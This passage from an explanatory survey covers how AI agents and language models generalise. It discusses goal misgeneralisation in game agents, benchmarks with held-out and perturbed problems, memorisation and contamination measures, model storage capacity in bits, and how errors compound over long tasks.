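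Agents missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. The maze game required more variety, because the agent kept heading for the corner where its target usually was until the researchers spread the target over quite a large region. So the number of training levels matters less than whether they vary the feature that will change later.

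### TAPE: changing only the rules

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) changes only the rules by which the environment develops, because when several things change at once it is hard to tell which change caused an agent to fail. The environment is a *cellular automaton*, a row of 32 cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update at once. Each cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight patterns three cells can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent does not know which rule applies, and it has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0.

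Pan trained seven kinds of agent on some of the rules and tested them on 30 others. He also doubled the time limit to 64 steps. The table gives the success rates of the best method, a middling one and the worst.

| Method | Training rules, 32 steps | Training rules, 64 steps | New rules, 32 steps | New rules, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN + RAD | 8.2% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| PPO | 7.0% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
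| DreamerV3 | 6.2% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Under new rules, each method's success rate fell by less than 3 percentage points, a loss of between a third and two-fifths of its successes. The drop is too consistent across the 20 training runs for each method to be chance. But the agents had hardly learned the game, so their near-zero scores provide little evidence about generalisation. Under rule 204, no cell changes unless the agent flips it, so the solution is to flip each 1 once. Two kinds of agent that trained on this rule alone still had a success rate of 0%. The main agents trained for 200,000 steps, compared with 200 million in Procgen.

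The task is also hard. A planning program that was given the rule, but whose search was limited, succeeded in only 18.7% of attempts. A program that inferred the rule from its observations reached 27.3% on the training rules and 20.2% on the new ones, which shows that much better results than the agents' are possible.

The new rules may also be harder. Of the 30 test rules that Pan's method selected, 22 are chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns. The planner failed on all 22 in a small check with one attempt per rule. Unless the training rules included a similar share of chaotic ones, part of the drop reflects difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

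Doubling the time limit lowered the agent's score, which is odd because an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so a longer limit only gives it more time for the same task. But the agent sees what fraction of its time has passed, and this fraction grows half as fast in the longer episodes. The drop may therefore show sensitivity to this unfamiliar rate rather than trouble with longer tasks.

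Pan also reports the average share of cells that are wrong at the end of an attempt, which could have shown partial progress. In every row this figure equals 1 minus the success rate, as it would if every failed attempt ended with all 32 cells wrong. Pan's explanation is that failures cluster near the maximum share of wrong cells. But in his results for the plain DQN method, 7.3% of attempts on training rules succeeded completely, and 13.2%, including those, ended with at most a tenth of the cells wrong. The average share of wrong cells could then be at most about 87%, yet the paper gives 92.7%. The reported averages therefore don't help to interpret the low success rates.

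### MAGMA-Bench: familiar, recombined and held-out tasks

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that direct one to three simulated robots. A model chooses skills such as "take", "put" or "clean", and the simulator carries them out. The benchmark has 12 families of tasks, including laundry, making coffee and deliveries. In some episodes a skill fails or the user changes the instructions halfway through.

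The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 261,646 example decisions and tested it on three kinds of task:

| Kind of task | What is new | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar | objects, goals and details | 38.19% | 35.08–41.40% |
| recombined | combinations of elements seen separately in training | 33.33% | 27.14–40.16% |
| held-out | the whole family, Packaging | 24.00% | 17.87–31.43% |

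The intervals for familiar and recombined tasks overlap, so recombination may have lowered the model's score only slightly or not at all. The lower score on Packaging is clearer, though it comes from only ten task designs in one family.

Task length explains about 3 of the 14 percentage points between the model's success rates on familiar tasks and on Packaging. The model's success rate falls from 72.73% on tasks that need 10 to 15 skills to 21.93% on those that need 66 to 90, as one would expect if errors accumulate over the steps. A relatively large share of Packaging tasks are long. If the model succeeded at its average rate for each length, it would complete about 33% of Packaging tasks, compared with 36% of the whole benchmark.

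However, Packaging uses only one robot, which should make it easier for this model. In a separate comparison without disturbances, the model succeeded in 67.6% of single-robot tasks and 11.4% of tasks with several robots. The true drop caused by an unfamiliar family could therefore be larger than 14 points.

Even Packaging was not entirely new, because it used the same way of calling skills as the training tasks. Bernat and colleagues do not claim transfer to new vocabulary or new robot bodies. Their three categories can be used only when researchers know what a model trained on, so they do not apply to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the paper compares with the small model.

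### XLand: very large spaces of games

Instead of adding levels to one game, researchers can also generate the games themselves. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, did this at the AI company DeepMind with XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. A program varies the landscape, the objects, the other players and the goals. It builds each goal from simple relations, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player:

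(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere) OR (see an opponent)

The agent earns a reward at every moment its goal is satisfied. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

The agent trained on 700,000 games, and the training process kept adjusting the choice of games to the agent's performance. This worked better than choosing games at random. The agent also did well on several games held back from training, which included Capture the Flag. It earned some reward in every test level that a person could solve. This is a low bar because an agent earns reward by satisfying the goal for even a moment, and the researchers describe its behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal. It often experimented until it recognised that it had reached its goal.

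In MAGMA-Bench's terms, Capture the Flag is closer to a recombined task than a held-out one. The agent had never played it, but the game's goal is to bring two cubes onto a certain floor, and its objects and relations are standard in XLand.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces a later version that also varies what happens when objects meet. In one task, for instance, the wrong pair of objects disappears when they meet. An agent may have to discover these rules by experimenting, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3, and the researchers measure how well it adapts within a few attempts.

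### Is a generator's variety too narrow?

All these tests are limited because a generator produces far less variety than the world contains. XLand's first version has a vast number of games but only three object colours and four shapes, and the controls and physics never change. A high score on new XLand games is therefore evidence of how well the agent would do in other worlds with those properties, but not of how it would cope with different controls.

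The moved coin shows that the problem is real, because the agents learned nothing from 100,000 levels about coins in other places. Further evidence comes from a study cited by Cobbe and colleagues. Justesen and colleagues (2018) found that agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

But the training levels do not have to include everything the agent will meet later. Placing coins in the rightmost fifth of a level was enough for agents to learn to find them anywhere, and the small model in MAGMA-Bench completed about a quarter of the tasks in a family it had never trained on. Only tests outside the generator can show how far an agent's skills extend beyond it.

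Generators also vary only what their designers thought of varying. By Chollet's distinction, a held-out level is new to the agent but varies in ways the developer already knew about. This matters most for physical robots. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a robot's skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's own body changes. A robot that recognises a new cup may be unable to grip it, and a movement that suits one arm may be impossible for another. When several such changes happen together, it is difficult to tell which of them the robot has to adapt to.

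## Rewritten problems for language models

The builder of a game generator can guarantee that a test level is new by choosing which seeds go into training. Developers of language models can't easily do the same, because the web text they train on may contain test questions. They commonly search this text for long passages that match a benchmark and delete them. But a search for matching words can miss a translation, a reworded question or a forum post that explains the answer.

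Researchers use *perturbation tests*, which change a known problem in a controlled way and measure how much a model's performance changes. A model that has only stored the old answer should fail on the new version, while a model that can solve problems of that kind should still succeed. It is hard to change a problem without also making it more difficult.

### GSM1k: new questions of the same kind

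The smallest change is to write a new test that resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, whose 1,319 test questions have been public since 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K examples and had to produce a problem that took a given number of steps to solve. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every review, and the team kept 1,205 of them so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

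The old and new problems seem to be about equally hard. When 19 people tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In another check, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones.

The worst models scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Chance doesn't explain a drop that large, because the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two tests is about 3 points for a model that scores around 80%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of 2024 did about equally well on both tests. This pattern is evidence that GSM1k isn't simply harder, since a harder test should lower every model's score, though the drop would be smaller for models already close to 100%.

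Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the problems in GSM1k, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the drops came from exposure to the test. A language model assigns a probability to each next piece of a text, and this probability tends to be higher for text that was in its training data. For a text of c characters, they calculated

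familiarity = (1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th piece of the text. Models with higher familiarity on the GSM8K test tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops, Math-Shepherd, had fairly low familiarity. The researchers suspect that its training passed on GSM8K's patterns of reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models were the opposite case. Their training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet they had hardly any drop. So finding test questions in the training data doesn't prove that a score is inflated, and removing them doesn't prove that it isn't.

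A private test also doesn't stay useful indefinitely. The team promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so later models may have trained on it.

### GSM-Symbolic: new names, new numbers and useless facts

A template can produce any number of new questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on them.

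They also made harder versions by adding clauses. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that, which comes to $31. Adding a drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24, and then adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 changes it to $18.

Finally, GSM-Symbolic added clauses that look relevant but do not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

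| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers had a small effect. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the typical rewritten set, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation.

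These small drops may be noise, however. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the original score comes from only 100 questions and has a large margin of error itself. Gemma2-9B, for example, lost 7.9 points. If all its answers are independent draws, the standard error of that difference is about 4.1 points, so the drop is 1.93 standard errors, just under the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results aren't statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will answer every version of it correctly, so there should be no random variation.

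That reply shows why variation is interesting, but it doesn't show that the average fell. The variation is also less dramatic than it looks. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, but its scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 that independent draws with the same average would give. A better test would compare each original question with its own 50 rewrites, because they share a template and differ only in the details.

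Slightly harder arithmetic may also explain some of the drop. The rewritten questions have more three-digit answers than the originals, and the share of correct calculations in Gemma2-9B's solutions fell from 98.9% to 98.3%. If a solution took four calculations, that change alone would lower accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

The drops caused by adding irrelevant clauses, by contrast, are far too large to be noise. Even o1-preview scored 15 points lower than on the ordinary rewrites. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

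The meaning of these failures is less clear. People fall for irrelevant clauses too, which is why exam setters use them, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison. Some of the questions, though not the one about kiwis, are also open to interpretation. In one, the model must work out how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins, when the buyer plans to give a few of each away. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader who assumes every clause matters might subtract it. The test therefore partly measures how a model guesses what the questioner wants.

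### MATH-Perturb: when the old method stops working

The original method still works on GSM-Symbolic's ordinary rewrites, with new numbers, so a model could do well by recognising the type of question and applying a memorised procedure. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of memorisation by changing problems so that the original procedure gives a wrong answer.

For MATH-Perturb, twelve doctoral students wrote two versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems for American high schools. The simple version can be solved by the original method, while the hard version needs a different method even though its wording stays close to the original.

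In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Order now matters, so there are 720 possible choices. The second presenter must sit between the other two, which allows 10 seats for the second presenter and two arrangements of the neighbours, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts, and about a third of its mistakes came from solving the original problem instead.

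| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions, but memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these versions are more difficult. Typical changes raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large for brute force. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard changes make the problems more complex.

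To separate the two causes, the researchers read 20 errors from each of two models, all on hard versions of problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors to memorisation, such as ignoring the new condition or using the old technique without checking that it still applied. They estimated 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models rarely just repeated the old answer. With only 20 cases, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. If the 40% estimate is right, memorised methods caused o1-mini to fail about 8 problems in every 100.

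The simple versions provide clearer evidence because results can be compared between the 164 problems from MATH's training set and the 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 32.3% on the original training problems but 7.3% on their simple rewrites. It scored 5.2% on the original test problems and 7.8% on their rewrites. If the rewrites were merely harder, its scores would have fallen on both sets, so MetaMath had almost certainly memorised many of the training problems. The comparison shows no sign of memorisation in o1-mini, which scored between 93% and 98% in all four cases.

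Giving models the original problem and its solution as an example helped with the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected many errors but caused nearly as many new ones, because models copied the example's method. The net gain on the hard versions was below 5 points for most models.

The researchers did not let the models run code, because a short search program solves many of the problems. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with ordinary tools.

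### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the questions the same and changed the rules for answering them. They describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer under a set of rules w. Their test uses a new w, as TAPE does for game-playing agents, whereas an ordinary held-out test uses a new x.

Addition in base 9 is an example of a rewritten problem. In everyday base 10, 35 + 47 = 82. In base 9, the right-hand digits add up to twelve, which is one nine plus three, so we write 3 and carry 1, which gives 83. The procedure is the same except that carrying starts at nine. Someone who has learned the general procedure can adapt, but memorised base-10 sums don't help.

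The eleven tasks also included:

- running programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0
- judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped
- locating objects on a map with rotated compass directions
- finding chords on a guitar with altered tuning

A model might fail such a task only because it has not understood the new rule. The researchers therefore added an easy check for each task, such as asking which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

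All four models in the study, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, generally did much worse under the altered rules, and in arithmetic some went from nearly perfect scores to nearly zero. But they still did better than chance on most tasks. Models that were better at the normal task also tended to be better at the altered one, so Wu and colleagues think ordinary benchmarks still carry useful information. There were exceptions, such as the map task, where GPT-4 had the best score under normal directions and the largest drop under altered ones.

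Altered rules may be harder as well as less familiar. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. On the map task, swapping north and south usually caused the smallest drop, perhaps because some graphics software measures vertical position downwards from the top of the screen. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but did not close it.

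People would probably slow down and make mistakes in base 9 too. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can overcome this with enough time, but they didn't test any people. The four models also had limited time to reason, since they all came out before reasoning models.

### A memorisation score

A drop in accuracy doesn't say how many of a model's correct answers depended on memory. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, define a score for this and test it on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Here is a small one:

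- Anna says: "Ben is a knave."
- Ben says: "We are both knights."

Anna must be a knight and Ben a knave, because if Ben were a knight, his statement would mean that Anna was one too, and her statement would then be false. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", Ben is the knight and Anna the knave. The same method solves both puzzles, which are about equally hard, but a memorised answer to the first is wrong for the second. A program can make such changes and compute the new answers.

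The score combines accuracy on the original puzzles with the *consistency ratio*, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change:

accuracy = solved / total

consistency = still solved / solved

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Putting the first two lines into the third, the number of solved puzzles cancels out:

memorisation score = (solved − still solved) / total

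So the score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not in the changed form. Suppose three models each try 1,000 puzzles (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Solved | Still solved after a change | Accuracy | Consistency | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B | 900 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

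Models A and B have the same accuracy, but more than half of B's accuracy depends on the exact puzzle. C has the lowest score only because it solves few puzzles, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

Careless reasoning also raises the score. A model that has memorised nothing and solves each puzzle with a probability of 80% would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Comparing the scores on training puzzles and unseen ones helps, because carelessness should affect both equally. Xie and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, after training them further on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. The scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, and reached about 0.5 on those with eight people. Changes to the logic lowered accuracy more than most changes to the wording did, except for one that made knights lie and knaves tell the truth, which reduced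 accuracy almost to zero.

### Memorising more and reasoning better

As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but the models also became more consistent. Both can rise because the score is a fraction of all puzzles, while consistency is a fraction of the puzzles solved before the change. For example, if a model first solves 300 of 1,000 puzzles and fails 180 of those after a change, its score is 0.18 and its consistency is 40%. If it later solves 900 and fails 360 of those after a change, its score is 0.36 and its consistency is 60%.

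Tests on unseen puzzles confirmed that the models were learning to solve them. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved results on other sizes. GPT-4o-mini at first solved almost no eight-person puzzles, where the chance of guessing all eight roles correctly is 1 in 256. After training on 10,000 examples that gave only the answers, it solved 52% of new ones.

Llama3-8B improved even when every answer in its training set was wrong. Unlike the random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment, these wrong answers often had some of the roles right, so the model could still learn from them. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

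### How many bits a model can store

All of these tests infer memorisation from mistakes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures stored information directly, in bits. The method relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, one can use the model to encode the text in −log₂ p bits, so the better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes.

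Ordinary text becomes predictable for two reasons: the model may have stored that particular text, or it may have learned grammar and facts that apply to many texts. Random text removes the second reason almost completely. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) has a helpful example, with random sequences that contain 704 bits each. A small language model at first needed 1,068 bits per sequence, because it expected real language. After further training, it needed only about 840 for random sequences it had never seen, because it had learned what random text is like in general. That saving is generalisation. Nothing general can bring the figure below 704, so the stored information in a sequence is

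stored bits = 704 − bits needed, or 0 if the model needs more than 704

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on data sets of increasing size. On random data, models in the GPT family stored more as the data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 5.4 billion bits, or about 675 megabytes. On real text, models memorised until they reached this capacity. Beyond that point, they began to generalise and stored less about particular examples.

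The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the design of the model, the length of training and the kind of data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts instead of random text. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with its own small models and got 0.78. The adapter study, which trains a small set of extra parameters on top of a finished model, reports up to 2.00 as a lower bound. Some of its larger data sets gave zero, because training stopped before the model had stored any one sequence well enough to count.

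A model's capacity is also weak evidence about whether it has memorised a particular benchmark, because a model far too small to memorise the web can still have plenty of room for a popular test. If storing a GSM8K test question and its answer takes 1,000 bits, the whole test takes 1.3 million bits, about a four-thousandth of what the 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold.

### What carries over to the models of 2026

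The perturbation results above come from models released between 2023 and early 2025, so they don't describe current systems. The drops were already shrinking for the strongest models in that period. When MATH problems were changed in hard ways, Llama-3.1-8B lost 73% of its successes, GPT-4o 41% and o1-mini 17%. On Knights and Knaves puzzles with eight people, OpenAI's o1 scored 86%, while the best of the other models Xie and colleagues tested without extra training scored 11%. Today's reasoning models probably lose much less on changed school arithmetic than the models of 2024 did, but these experiments can't show how much less, or whether harder problems would cause drops as large as the earlier ones.

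Exposure to test questions is still a problem in 2026. In February, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix faults in real software and automatic tests check the result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, found faulty tests too.

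The two faults can reinforce each other. If a test accepts only the original programmers' fix, a model that has memorised that fix will pass, while a model that works out a different but correct fix will fail. A higher score on such problems may therefore indicate worse generalisation.

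## Puzzles and chains of steps made longer under control

A model that can solve a problem may still fail at a longer version of it. Researchers call the length of a task its *horizon*, but they use the term for at least four different quantities.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

A task's horizon can mean its *decision horizon*, the number of dependent steps or decisions it requires. For example, in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count eight necessary actions, from the search to the checkout, for an agent to find and buy wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site.

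In reinforcement learning, the horizon is usually the span over which a learner counts future reward. The learner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. This horizon is a setting of the learner, so it does not measure the length of the headphones task.

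Ajeya Cotra used the word "horizon" differently in her 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of *effective horizon length* as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear with a given confidence whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. She measured it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. For the shopping agent, the effective horizon could be much longer than one purchase if slow pages and random faults make it hard to distinguish a better agent from a lucky one. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra considered values from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years), and this was the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. Moving from the shortest horizons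 to the longest raised her central estimate of the computation needed for training from about 10³² operations to about 10³⁷.

The fourth meaning is human working time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo proposes grading AI systems against people who have limited time. A *t-AGI* beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t per task. For example, a 1-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering trivia questions or recognising objects. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, also uses human working time for its time horizon. The AI Futures Project traces the current use of the word "horizon" to Ngo more than to Cotra.

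These quantities needn't rise together. An hour of human work might consist of three difficult decisions or a thousand routine ones. Wang and colleagues complain that benchmarks define horizons inconsistently, which makes results hard to compare. They propose the *intrinsic horizon* H\*, the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could finish the task. Buying the headphones has H\* = 8, even if an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one of them. Similarly, doubling the time limit in TAPE gave agents longer episodes but did not make the task longer.

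### How errors compound

The simplest model of a long task assumes that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and H steps with probability

P(success) = p^H

To find the length at which this probability has fallen to some level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln s / ln p

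If errors are independent and any error causes failure, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005). With 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

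Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% would add half a point to a single-step score, but would take the agent from 69 steps to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests made of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing even as the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially. They note that Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he called language models of this type doomed on one of his slides. The formula is compatible with either view, because the length it predicts depends on how close p gets to 1.

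Real tasks fit the formula only roughly. The small model's success rate in MAGMA-Bench fell from 73% on tasks with about 12.5 skills to 22% on tasks with about 78. The formula predicts 14% for the longer tasks, based on the 73% rate for the shorter ones. It does not account for the fact that a robot can sometimes retry a failed skill, or that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

### Adding numbers from a dictionary

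A model can fail a long task because of a bad plan, missing knowledge or a mistake in executing the plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that isolates execution. They gave the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "river" for −30, the total after these two words is −18. The task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

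In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. By the formula, its average accuracy per turn was at most about 95.5%. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that only a larger model might have.

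Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To separate the effect of the growing text from that of the models' earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, so the growing text did some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record was correct, but wrong answers in it still lowered their accuracy.

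Self-conditioning contradicts the assumption that steps are independent, but it begins only after a first mistake, so it can't reduce the chance of a run with no mistakes, which is what p^H describes. The growing text can reduce that chance, because it lowers p even when every earlier step was correct. Self-conditioning matters when a task tolerates errors or allows the agent to repair them, as most real work does, because a model that has made a mistake is then less likely to recover.

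Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Removing the earlier turns also helped ordinary models, which supports the second explanation.

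In a last experiment, the researchers put all the words into one turn and searched for the largest number of them that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy per step that the formula implies.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
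| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The first two models scored almost the same on single steps, but one completed five times as many steps as the other. Without written reasoning, the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 completed no more than six steps.

These figures do not apply directly to other tasks. Numbers can be added in any order, so the steps within one turn do not depend on one another, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory do them in parallel. They consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

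### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had already tested long chains of steps at Apple, but left the planning to the models. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
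- Checker Jumping: swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones, using slides and jumps that only go forwards.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models were ahead on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning,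 although most were far below their length limits.

The researchers took the collapse as a sign that the models lack general problem-solving ability. But a constant error rate per move can produce a similar collapse on Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. The table shows what happens to a solver that gets 99.5% of moves right at every puzzle size.

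| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of puzzles with nine disks, and its accuracy did collapse at nine.

Other results do not fit an error rate that stays the same for every puzzle size. With such a rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in large and very large puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but went wrong before move 50 with 12. So the size of the puzzle affected its moves from early on.

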